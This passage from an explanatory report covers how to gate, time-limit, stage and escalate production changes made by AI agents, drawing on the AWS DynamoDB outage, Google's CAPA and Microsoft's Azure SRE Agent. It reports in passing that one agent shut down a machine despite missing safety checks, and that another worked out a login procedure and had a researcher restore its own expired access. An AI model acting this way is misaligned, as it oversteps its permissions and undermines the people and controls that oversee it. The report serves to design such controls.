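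The record is short and contains only incidents that someone noticed and wrote down. A 30-day record has only about a one in three chance of containing a problem that occurs once every three months. The team may also tune the check to the incidents it already knows about, as it may with a copy of the system. Measurements can also become outdated as services change. KL and colleagues found that checks that had once worked well stopped measuring what they were meant to measure, and the people who wrote them had moved on to other work.

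### Running the check without enforcing it

A gate can also run in "shadow mode", where it records its decision on every real change but blocks nothing. The team then sees what happens after every change, including those the gate would have stopped, and can estimate both rates under real conditions.

The harmful changes do their damage in the meantime, so this method suits changes that are easy to undo. It is also slow: if 1% of changes are harmful, the team needs about 5,000 changes to see 50 harmful ones, which takes 50 days at 100 changes a day. The results also depend on the team's ability to notice harm. If the gate correctly flags a change that silently corrupts old invoices, and nobody discovers the corruption, the team will record a false alarm.

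Once the gate starts blocking changes, the team no longer sees what those changes would have done. Meta partly solves this by looking at what engineers did next, such as whether they retried the same change after a rollback. With this information, it improved its checks and reduced their false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers then reviewed 500 randomly chosen alarms and found that the company's figure was about right.

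That review covered only changes that had triggered an alarm, so it could not find harmful changes that had passed. KL and colleagues do not report a catch rate, and a falling false alarm rate does not by itself show that a gate has improved, since a check that never stops anything has no false alarms. A team can fill part of this gap by closely examining a random sample of passed changes some weeks later.

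### Comparing incidents before and after

None of these methods directly shows whether the gate has reduced harm. To assess that, a team can compare the number of incidents before and after introducing the gate, as ByteDance did with Crescent.

Small numbers make this comparison unreliable. Suppose a company has 12 incidents in the year before the gate and six in the year after. If the gate had no effect and each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, the second year would have six or fewer about 12% of the time. Companies also tend to introduce a gate after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without it. New staff, better tools or fewer changes could also explain an improvement.

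A controlled comparison avoids most of these problems. The team randomly assigns changes to two groups, enforces the gate's decisions in one and only records them in the other. Suppose 1% of changes cause harm without the gate and 0.2% with it. The team needs about 1,500 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. About 15 harmful changes would then reach production in the group without enforcement. That is acceptable if the changes are small and reversible, but not if they delete customer data.

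### How strong the evidence is for AI operations systems

Zhao and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to August 2026, grades AI systems for running online services by the strongest test that each one has had:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | Whether it works |
| E1 | A benchmark, including planted faults | How the system handles naturally occurring failures |
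| E2 | Replay of real incidents | How it performs without hindsight |
| E3 | Real use, a trial in shadow mode or a user study | Whether results improve |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | – |

The grade applies only to the part that someone tested. If a company uses a program to collect data in production, but a language model interprets that data only in an offline test, the model's diagnosis still gets the offline-test grade.

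Twelve of the survey's 22 systems had E3 evidence, but most of it concerned advice or investigation.

Only two of the 22, Nissist and STRATUS, could change a live system. Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carries out the actions its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, rated E3. STRATUS, which has automatic undo, has benchmark evidence rated E1, and neither system has E4 evidence.

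Part of the reason is that a controlled comparison in production exposes real users to the system's mistakes. The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature is for Narya, a system that predicts failures and chooses preventive actions. Its developers measured the results in production for 15 months, which was practical because Narya could choose from only a small set of actions.

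Zhao and colleagues recommend expanding an agent's authority in the same way, starting with frequent, reversible actions whose results software can verify. If the agent's tools or working conditions change substantially, they would withdraw that authority and return the agent to shadow mode until new tests support restoring it.

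## Limiting how long and how widely a change can run

Limits on time keep a change from running in conditions that nobody checked. Limits on scope reduce the damage from whatever the check missed.

### Three time limits

The term "execution window" can refer to three different limits:

| Time limit | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| From the check to the execution | Production drifts, and the change runs in conditions that nobody checked |
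| How long an approval or credential stays valid | Someone reuses an old approval or finds a forgotten password |
| How long an automated run may last before a new check | A long job keeps acting on what was true when it began |

Suppose a team approves an agent's plan to delete 400 unused disks, one every three seconds for 20 minutes. If the agent starts an hour after the check, someone may already be using one of the disks. If the approval never expires, the agent could run the same plan next month, when disks with the same names hold new data. Even if the agent starts at once, a colleague could begin using disk 390 while the agent is deleting disk 10.

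An approval should name one change, work once and expire at a stated time. The gate can then issue a credential that covers only that change and expires soon afterwards. A token that lasted 15 minutes would almost certainly have expired before the PocketOS agent found it. The service receiving the request should check the expiry against its own clock, because a delayed program may fail to detect that its credential has expired.

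For long runs, the limit can apply to the number of actions as well as the time, since an agent can do a lot in a minute. In the scheme Bilal and colleagues propose, each level of autonomy has its own execution budget, permitted tools and rollback duties.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ, the chance that at least one arrives within time t is

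1 − e^(−λt)

If six changes an hour affect something the check relied on, the checked state has a 39% chance of being out of date after five minutes and about a 5% chance after 30 seconds. To keep the chance below 1%, the automated change would have to start within six seconds of the check.

The rate λ depends heavily on what the check relied on. Liu, Scott and colleagues report in *CAPA* that each of Google's data centre networks has a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average, but a controller software upgrade only every two weeks. At these rates, a plan that depends on every piece of hardware has a 58% chance of being out of date after half an hour, compared with 0.15% for a plan that depends only on the controller's version. A team can estimate λ for its own checks by counting past changes to the items that each check reads.

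An action may still be safe when the check behind it is out of date. If there are six relevant changes an hour, and one in 20 would make the planned action harmful, a five-minute gap after the check carries a risk of about 2.5%.

The formula also assumes a steady rate, but real changes come in bursts. During an outage, engineers and automatic repair programs may make ten times as many changes as usual. A 30-second gap then carries the same 39% risk as a five-minute gap at the usual rate. Outages are also when an agent is most likely to propose an urgent repair.

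### Checking again at the moment of writing

Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies it in agents that operate a web browser. An agent looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing what to click and then clicks, but the page may have changed in the meantime. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can appear over the spot where the agent was about to click.

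The researchers tested ten agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows a price of $500, which changes to $700 while the agent is planning. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that chose a button by its identity in the page's code often coped when the layout moved, but this did not help when only the price changed.

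Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor that records changes to the page and cancels the click if it finds any. This shortens the unprotected gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. If the page changes at random six times an hour, the chance that it changes during that gap is about 1 in 6,000. But the operator of a hostile website could try to time a change to fall within the gap.

A lock can close the gap completely for the data it covers. The program takes the lock, reads the condition again, writes only if the condition still holds, and releases the lock. A database can often do all this in one command. For the online shop that wants to relabel unpaid orders, the command might be:

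```
UPDATE orders SET label = 'expired'
WHERE id = 5012 AND paid_at IS NULL;
```

If the database recorded a payment just before this command, the condition fails and the label doesn't change. A short wait between reading the state and running the command only makes it less likely that the state is outdated. With a 30-second wait and six changes an hour, about five runs in every hundred would still act on an outdated state.

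The recheck covers only the conditions written into it and the data behind the lock. It can miss, for example, a payment that a customer's bank has approved but the shop's database has not yet recorded. As with STRATUS's lock, an engineer or program that doesn't take the lock can still change the data.

Locks can also fail because they expire. Most are set to expire so that a crashed program cannot hold one forever. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lock and then pauses, perhaps because its computer is clearing memory. The lock expires, and another program takes it and writes. The first program then resumes and writes too, even though it no longer holds the lock. Checking the expiry just before writing does not solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request after the program has sent it, as happened for about 90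 seconds in one incident at GitHub.

Kleppmann's solution is a "fencing token", a number that increases each time a program takes the lock. If the first program gets 33 and the second gets 34, the storage service rejects any write marked 33 once it has processed one marked 34. This works no matter how long the pause lasts or what the clocks show, but the storage service has to check the numbers itself.

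There is little research on this problem in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only two papers on it, one by Jiang and colleagues and the other *Mind the Gap*, by Lilienthal and Hong (2025). *Mind the Gap* combined three countermeasures: rewriting the agent's instructions, monitoring whether the state had changed, and merging separate tools into one. These reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

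### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19, 2025, an outdated check led to one of the largest cloud outages of the year. It began in AWS's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted much longer.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that manages DynamoDB's DNS records, which tell customers' computers where to connect. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently so that the work continues if one copy fails. The outage developed as follows:

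1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It was, so the Enactor began to update DynamoDB's addresses one at a time.
2. This Enactor ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every address, then started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. The delayed Enactor reached the region's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now wrong.
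5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The main address no longer led anywhere.

The Enactors did use a lock. In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explains that each update first confirmed that the Enactor still held the lock for that address. If it did not, the whole update failed. One Enactor was delayed because it lost the competition for the lock several times in a row and had to wait after each attempt. When it finally got the lock, it passed the check and wrote the old plan.

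The lock worked, but the update checked only that the Enactor held it, when it also needed to check that the Enactor's plan was newer than the one in force. AWS could have prevented the overwrite by comparing the plans' numbers within the same locked update. This check would also block a deliberate return to an old plan, so an engineer who wanted to restore one would have to reissue it under a new number.

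The programs could not repair the damage themselves. Howard explains that every update also saved a pointer to the previous plan, so that an operator could return to it. That plan had been deleted, and the software could not handle a missing plan, so every later update failed until engineers restored the records by hand.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a small formal model. The fault cannot occur when an Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in one uninterruptible step. It appears when the model splits this work into three steps, which lets several Enactors work at the same time.

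AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage. Surfing Complexity (2025) reports that AWS engineers built one afterwards and found that later changes had introduced a fault that the original design did not have. A correct proof of the original design would therefore not have prevented the outage. A team that relies on a proof of its gate has to repeat the proof whenever it changes the gate.

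### What short windows cost

A short window does not prevent damage from a change that is harmful from the start, such as the nine-second PocketOS deletion. A short window can also block legitimate work. In some of Jiang and colleagues' tests, one-time passwords expired while the agent was still planning, so it had to start again. If planning always took longer than the password lasted, the agent could never log in.

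The same thing happened on a much larger scale during the AWS outage. AWS uses leases to manage the servers that run its customers' virtual machines. A lease is a permission that lapses unless the management software renews it. The software needs DynamoDB to renew leases, so they slowly expired during the outage. After DynamoDB recovered, the software had so many leases to replace that its attempts timed out before they finished. It put the failed attempts back in the queue, which made the delays worse. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the management servers, and they restored all the leases about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

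Expired credentials prolonged the disruption to another AWS service, Redshift, which analyses large data sets. When the credentials on its machines expired, an automatic process tried to replace the machines but could not start new ones, so some customers' systems stayed unavailable until the early morning of October 21. A team that shortens its credentials' lifetime should first work out how long it would take to renew all of them at once. If renewal takes 40 minutes and the credentials last only 15, a brief failure of the issuing service will cause a long outage.

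Some changes cannot finish within a short window. Copying 300 million database rows into a new column at 10,000 rows a second takes more than eight hours. The team can divide the work into stages, each of which leaves the system working:

1. Add the new column and leave it empty.
2. Change the application so that it writes new values to both columns.
3. Copy the old values in 500 batches of about a minute each, with a fresh check before every batch.
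4. Compare the two columns, then have the application read from the new one.
5. Delete the old column some weeks later, under a separate approval.

If each check in the third stage takes five seconds, the checks add about 42 minutes. When the window closes, the gate should let the current batch finish but not start another, because stopping a job halfway through a write can do more damage than letting it finish.

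Hurry also leads people to skip checks. In December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, were rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. They released the main change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle that change, so they switched the tool off with a second one. Cloudflare explains that the second change went through a system that does not release changes gradually. The engineers expected no effect on customers, but the change started an outage that affected 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes.

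### How Google limits changes to its networks

CAPA ("containment and prevention architecture") controls changes to the networks inside Google's data centres. At least 58% of the outages in these networks since 2018 resulted from management operations such as upgrades, repairs and new configurations. Google's engineers already knew the standard precautions, but dozens of teams and hundreds of engineers had to apply them, and gaps kept causing outages.

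CAPA therefore puts the precautions in one place. It divides Google's software into a top layer that plans changes, a bottom layer that carries customers' traffic, and a thin layer between them that regulates changes. The bottom layer's management interfaces accept requests only from the regulating layer. A team can write a new planning program without building its own safeguards, because every change it proposes has to pass through that layer.

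Suppose a program wants to reconfigure some of the links that connect a data centre to the outside world. It first asks the regulating layer to "drain" them, which means moving their traffic elsewhere:

1. The regulating layer checks that the program has permission to do this.
2. It checks the limits on how many such operations may run at once and how quickly they may follow one another.
3. It checks the network's health and whether enough capacity would remain. If not, the request waits.
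4. It drains the links a few at a time and keeps watching for problems such as lost data.
5. If a problem appears before the drain is complete, it can return the traffic to the links automatically.

The program may change the configuration only after that, and only if it passes the same checks again. Because the links carry no traffic, a bad configuration should harm nobody at first.

The capacity rule also limits how many operations can run together. Most parts of the network have four independent sections, and any three can carry the traffic. A drain therefore has to wait if another section is already out of use, whether for an upgrade or because it failed. The rule applies regardless of an operation's purpose, and Liu and colleagues call it the only preventive check of the network's internal condition they have found that suits every kind of operation.

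Rate limits matter even more when software makes the changes. If an agent applies a wrong setting to 30 servers a minute and the alarm takes ten minutes to go off, 300 servers will be affected by then. With a limit of one server every five minutes, at most three will be. But under that limit a legitimate job on 300 servers would take about 25 hours, so Google sets separate limits for different operations, and senior staff review them.

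In one case, a bug changed Google's plans for all of its data centre networks at once, and automatic programs began a huge number of operations to make the networks match. The rate limits held most of them back, and the unusual queue triggered an alert. The few operations that ran caused no damage because they affected only drained equipment. In another case, a program tried to retire switches across several parts of a network instead of one. CAPA rejected the request because some of the switches were still carrying traffic.

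### How much CAPA has helped

Liu and colleagues reviewed the outages that management operations caused between 2018 and 2022, and judged that CAPA's measures had reduced or could have prevented or reduced 84% of them. More than one measure could apply to the same outage:

| Measure | Share of outages where it applied |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, monitoring and stopping on failure | 74% |
| Protected capacity | 47% |
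| Backup routes to the outside network | 21% |
| Isolation of each network from the others | 11% |

People who built or used the system made these judgments in hindsight. It is easier to see that a rate limit would have stopped a known fault than to choose the right limit beforehand. Most of these outages happened with some form of rate limiting already in place.

The measured results are stronger evidence. Google counts an incident when a network loses at least 5% of its test traffic for at least five minutes. The figures below cover incidents that management operations caused. They take the network's growth into account and set 2018 to 1:

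| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 1.0 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.0 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Between 2018 and 2022, the number of incidents fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%. The change in duration depends heavily on which years are compared. Duration fell by 97% from 2019 to 2022 but rose by 80% from 2021 to 2022. One outage in 2019 accounts for 73% of the total duration over all five years.

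These figures do not prove that CAPA caused the decline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Google introduced it in parts over several years and had no comparison group, because customers would not accept an experiment with their reliability. Liu and colleagues also call CAPA both Google's "primary" investment in reliability and its "only" investment against faulty operations, so it is somewhat unclear what else changed. Still, the number of incidents stayed at about a quarter of its 2018 level for three years, and the prevented cases show how the measures work, so CAPA probably accounts for much of the decline, although its exact share is unknown.

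The outages that CAPA did not prevent show what to watch for in similar systems:

- **Work outside the software.** Technicians unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic.
- **Bugs in the safeguard.** An error in the draining process itself caused brief losses of data for seven minutes. The rate limits kept the damage small.
- **A wrong measure of health.** CAPA's capacity check assumed that traffic would spread in proportion to the speed of each link. After a faulty update it spread evenly, and the slower links became congested.

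In one outage, before CAPA required drains for this kind of change, a program removed many working switches along with the test programs that would have reported the loss. Monitoring showed no problem because it was no longer receiving measurements from the affected machines. A gate should therefore treat missing measurements as a reason to stop.

### Closing the other routes to production

A gate protects production only if every change has to pass through it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company released new software first to its own employees, then to free customers and then to everyone else, and reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped this process and reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Two of them caused global outages in November and December 2025.

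A configuration change can do as much damage as new software because it alters how the software behaves. Cloudflare has built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes in stages, as it does new software. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. Engineers can add other dangerous types of settings to Snapstone as they find them, without writing new safeguards for each one.

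To find unguarded routes, a team can list every credential that can write to production and the program that holds it. Any credential that the gate does not hold is a way around it. An agent can use one without ill intent if it finds that the permitted route is slow or blocked and another works.

The single gate can become an obstacle in an emergency. CAPA's regulating layer relies on services that rely on the networks it manages, so a large enough outage could disable the tools needed to end it. Google keeps separate emergency tools, tests them regularly on a small scale, and has them share as much code as possible with the everyday ones. During Cloudflare's outages, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. The company then built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. Agents should not be able to use these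 emergency tools or backup access.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a change first reaches a small part of production and spreads only if that part stays healthy. The release is also a test that no sandbox can replace, because it uses real traffic, data and hardware. It exposes the change to faults that ByteDance's emulator could not reproduce, such as congestion and failing devices.

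Suppose a service handles 60,000 requests a minute, and a change makes one request in a thousand fail. If the team releases the change to everyone, about 300 requests fail in the first five minutes. If it starts with 1% of the traffic, only about three fail, and the team still has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In practice, some requests always fail for other reasons, so it takes more traffic to be sure that the failure rate has risen.

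The first stage therefore needs enough traffic as well as enough time. Graphite, which sells code review tools, quotes Amazon's advice to wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 to a particular function. A hundred requests would reveal a fault that breaks one request in ten, but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that breaks one in a thousand.

A typical Amazon release also pauses for at least one hour after the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. With six later groups, the pauses alone add up to at least 25 to 37 hours, so a short execution window can't cover the whole release. The approval should cover the sequence of stages, with a new check of production and a new credential for each stage.

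The order of the stages matters too. Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first, which limits the harm to paying ones, but a fault in a feature that only paying customers use will not appear until later. The first stage should include at least a few users of every important feature. AWS avoids changing several Availability Zones in a region at the same time. These are groups of data centres that AWS keeps separate so that customers can switch to another if one fails, which they could not do if a faulty change reached all of them at once.

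### Rolling back automatically

A staged release limits the damage only if someone or something stops it when it goes wrong. At Cloudflare, each team defines in advance which measurements indicate a failed release and how to respond. If a stage fails, the rollback starts automatically.

To prepare for a rollback, the team must keep the previous version and make sure that version can read any data the new one has written. The rollback credential must also last longer than the credential for the change. If both expire after 15 minutes and a fault appears after 20, the gate will no longer have the access it needs to roll back the change.

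It can also be hard to know what to roll back. Cloudflare released changes to one of its systems more than 50 times in a week, and the releases often overlapped. If errors rise while three releases are in progress, reversing the latest one may not help. Leaving a gap between releases that affect the same service makes the cause easier to find, but slows the rollout of changes. CAPA's automatic rollback can reverse a drain that is still in progress, but not one that it has already reported as complete, or the changes that follow it.

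Automatic responses without a limit can prolong an outage, as the restarts in Microsoft's Swedish outage did. Later in the AWS outage, false failures began to appear in the health checks for load balancers, which spread requests across servers, because new machines did not yet have working network connections. The health-check system repeatedly took healthy equipment out of service and put it back, then moved traffic away from entire zones. Engineers had to switch off this automatic response to restore the capacity. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

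## Passing a change to a person for decision

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that helps run cloud services, had instructions to shut down virtual machines once they passed five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent's memory held a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, so it shut the machine down anyway. In its account of a year of running the agent, Microsoft writes that the agent should have stopped and escalated.

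The agent had permission to shut down the machine, and no check had failed. Microsoft had an approval policy, but the command took a route it didn't cover. An escalation path has to specify in advance what sends a change to a person, who that person is, what they see, how long they have and what happens if they don't answer. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce these rules.

### What should trigger an escalation

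| Trigger | Example | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | A rule rejects a plan that deletes a production disk | Whether the check is wrong, if someone still needs the change |
| Inconclusive check | The logs that a check reads are unavailable | Whether to wait or look for other evidence |
| Irreversible action | A large payment to a new supplier | Whether to do it at all |
| Disagreement between checks | A simulator passes a change and a second check rejects it | Which check is right |

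When a change fails a check, the gate should normally reject it and give the agent the reason. A person should get involved only if the agent keeps resubmitting the change or someone disputes the result.

People's time is better spent on changes that the checks disagree about. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and two independent checks each catch 80% of harmful changes and stop 10% of harmless ones. About 42 changes fail both checks, and 77% of these are harmful, so the gate can refuse them without asking anyone. About 187 changes fail only one check, and 9% of these are harmful. Refusing them all would block 171 harmless changes, while allowing them all would let 16 harmful ones through.

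Microsoft currently uses a simpler rule in production. The agent may read freely, every change needs approval, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. The company is building a separate guard that scores each action on the operation, the target and the evidence behind it. A guard like this would have passed the shutdown to a person because the logs were missing.

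### Who decides and what they see

The best person to ask is usually whoever is on call for the affected service. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, warns that approvers far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Many regulations require segregation of duties, which means nobody may approve their own change. When an agent writes a change, the person who gave it the task should count as the author. Otherwise, one person could have an agent write a harmful change and then approve it themselves.

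The approver must also be authorized to make the change themselves. Microsoft requires that an agent never widen the authority of the person it is acting for, so someone who isn't allowed to delete a database can't have the agent delete it for them.

The request should come from the gate, never from the agent. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent's access to GitHub expired. The agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use. The researcher's only role was to give the agent access that the system was supposed to control.

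If the gate had escalated the shutdown, its notice might have looked like this (the details are invented):

```
DECISION NEEDED BY 14:25 UTC                     Request 4127
If nobody answers by then, the change will NOT run.

Change:        Shut down virtual machine billing-03
Environment:   PRODUCTION
Requested by:  Cost-saving agent, for the finance systems team
Sent to:       Billing engineer on call (backup from 14:17)

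Why it was held: 2 of 5 safety checks have no result.
  Passed:      No users logged in
               Processor use under 2% for 7 days
               No recent disk writes
  No result:   Requests received in the last 30 days
               Other services that depend on this machine
  Cause:       Logging service down since 14:02

If it is wrong:   Tonight's invoices may not go out (23:00)
To undo it:       Restart, about 6 minutes
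Cannot be undone: Files on the temporary disk are lost
Cost of waiting:  About $4 a day

Choose:  Reject / Hold until logs return / Approve once

Fingerprint of the tested command: 9f3a...c21e
System state checked at: 14:10
```

Waiting costs only $4, so the decision is easy: saving that much isn't worth the risk of losing a night's invoices. Many approval prompts show only the command and omit the cost of waiting. The notice also puts the missing results above the buttons, since three passed checks might otherwise look like enough to approve the change.

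The reviewer does not see the agent's own explanation at first, because people tend to accept an automated system's suggestions without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong command. The reviewer can open the explanation after reading the facts that the gate collected itself.

### When nobody answers

The notice gives the first engineer seven minutes and the backup eight. After that the request lapses, and the agent has to submit it again with fresh checks.

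If the reviewer doesn't respond, the right default is not to execute the change, because silence contains no information about it. The reviewer may be asleep, or may have seen the notice and started to investigate. If silence counted as approval, the gate would be weakest at night and during busy periods, and an agent that sent enough requests could get some approved because nobody had time to read them.

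Holding a change by default when no one responds is also cheaper in most cases. Suppose 20% of escalated changes are harmful, each harmful change causes a $500,000 loss, and holding a good change until morning costs $2,000. The expected cost of running a change without a response is $100,000, compared with $1,600 (80% of $2,000) for holding it.

During an outage, holding a change can cost more than running it. If the outage costs $10,000 a minute and the held change is a fix with the same 20% risk, each minute of waiting has an expected cost of $8,000, because there is an 80% chance that the fix would have worked. After 12.5 minutes without an answer, the expected cost of waiting exceeds that of running the fix. Similarly, if the agent asks at 11:30 p.m. on a Sunday for approval to renew a certificate that expires at midnight, and nobody answers, the website goes down.

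Neither case requires the gate to treat silence as approval. The agent can ask about the certificate a week earlier. The team can approve a smaller step for the outage beforehand, such as the earlier trial on one server in fifty. If nobody answers, the gate takes that step and keeps calling people.

### Overriding the gate in an emergency

Sometimes a person knows that a change is necessary and the gate will not allow it, perhaps because the outage has also disabled the simulator. An override for such cases could work as follows:

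1. The person leading the response names the exact change and gives a reason.
2. A second engineer confirms it, unless nobody can be reached within two minutes.
3. The gate issues a credential for that change alone, which expires after 30 minutes, and notifies the rest of the team.
4. The change skips only the check that is blocking it. Rate limits, monitoring and rollback stay on.

The last step matters because people in a hurry make more mistakes, as in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025.

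Keeping the agent from using the override or other emergency tools is harder than it sounds. Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel.

Someone who took no part in the decision should review each override within a working day. Running the skipped check on the system as it was at the time of the override is the most useful part of the review. If the change passes, the only problem was that the check was too slow or unavailable, and fixing that may prevent the next override. If the check rejects a change that turned out to be harmless, the rejection is a false alarm. If it rejects a change that did damage, the team should examine why the person overrode the check and whether the rules for overrides are too loose.

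DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in emergencies. If a team overrides its gate every week, its normal process is probably still too slow for that, and its engineers will get used to working without the gate.

### How many changes people can review

The review workload depends heavily on how cautious the gate is. GuardedAct, which simulates an agent's repair before running it, escalates every repair that scores below a threshold. For a team with 200 changes a day, the table applies the rates Cai and colleagues measured and assumes ten minutes per review.

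| Threshold | Changes escalated | Review time per day | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% (10) | 1.7 hours | 12% | 94% |
| 0.55 | 28% (56) | 9.3 hours | Under 4% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 50% (100) | 16.7 hours | Under 4% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 80% (160) | 26.7 hours | Under 2% | 65% |

If the harm rate is the share of changes that do harm, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.55 prevents at least 16 harmful changes a day and adds 7.7 hours of review, or less than half an hour for each one prevented. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another ten hours and prevents at most eight more, or at least 75 minutes each. Cai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.7. They tested repairs during outages, so a team whose changes are mostly routine would probably escalate fewer of them.

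The recovery rate falls because the system does not execute repairs by default. At the highest threshold, more than a third of the failures lasted longer than five minutes, mainly because more repairs were waiting for a person.

Daily totals don't show how long requests wait. Suppose one reviewer receives 24 requests at random times in an eight-hour day, each taking about ten minutes. The reviewer is busy half the time, and by a standard queueing formula a request waits ten minutes on average before the review starts. With 43 requests, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to about an hour and a half. At that load, with a 15-minute deadline, about three-quarters of the requests would lapse before anyone looked at them.

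### What happened when AI doubled the output

A team with too many requests may also review them less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

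Output per developer doubled after ten months. The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
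| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, even though their share fell from 39% to 21%, because the total grew so much. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

An approval without a comment may mean the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or that they barely looked. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, perhaps because the lost human reviews had not been catching much, or because the AI reviews replaced them well. He and colleagues are cautious about both explanations because counts of reversed changes miss many defects and incidents. They advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, and to set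 targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related repositories on GitHub and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

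### Whether approval prevents failures

DORA's 2019 report found that organisations requiring approval from an outside board or a senior manager delivered software more slowly, and it found no evidence that their changes failed less often. The report suggests that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. *Accelerate* (2018) by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also found no correlation between outside approval and the rate of failed changes.

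Team Topologies also quotes a financial regulator's review, which found that such boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw and that some rejected none in 2019. The 90% figure is weaker evidence against the boards than it looks, because a perfect board would approve 95% of changes if only 5% were harmful. A year without any rejections is harder to defend, unless the board saw very few changes or teams withdrew the bad ones before the meeting.

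These studies compare organisations that chose their own procedures, and those with riskier systems may be more likely to have a board. If so, an equal failure rate could mean that the board helps. DORA's results also concern people outside the team who approve whole releases. DORA still favours human review by a colleague during development, along with automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

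That advice predates coding agents, and DORA's newer work suggests that they make it harder to follow. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increases the amount of software that teams deliver but often reduces stability. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), as summarised by InfoQ (2026), predicts that productivity will dip at most organisations before it improves, partly because of a "verification tax", the time that people spend reviewing AI-written code. Organisations also have to adapt testing and change approval to the larger volume.

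Microsoft reached a similar conclusion from running its agent. Requiring approval for every meaningful action leaves a person operating the system "one click at a time", while approving only the plan leaves the agent's later actions unchecked, even though it may change the plan between any two steps. Microsoft therefore wants to keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences and let the agent handle more of the low-risk ones. It admits that the part of the system that would distinguish between these two kinds of action is its least settled, and it gives no figures on how often its reviewers have stopped a harmful action.

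The evidence against human approval therefore applies mostly to approvals requested too often, or from people who know too little about the change. A team can test its reviewers with planted faults, as it would test a gate. If they approve six of 20 faulty requests, they catch about 70%, and the team should not count on more than that.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened its approvals after several outages of its shopping site. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change. An internal briefing had described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and linked them to AI-assisted changes.

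Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one engineer's error have too broad an effect.

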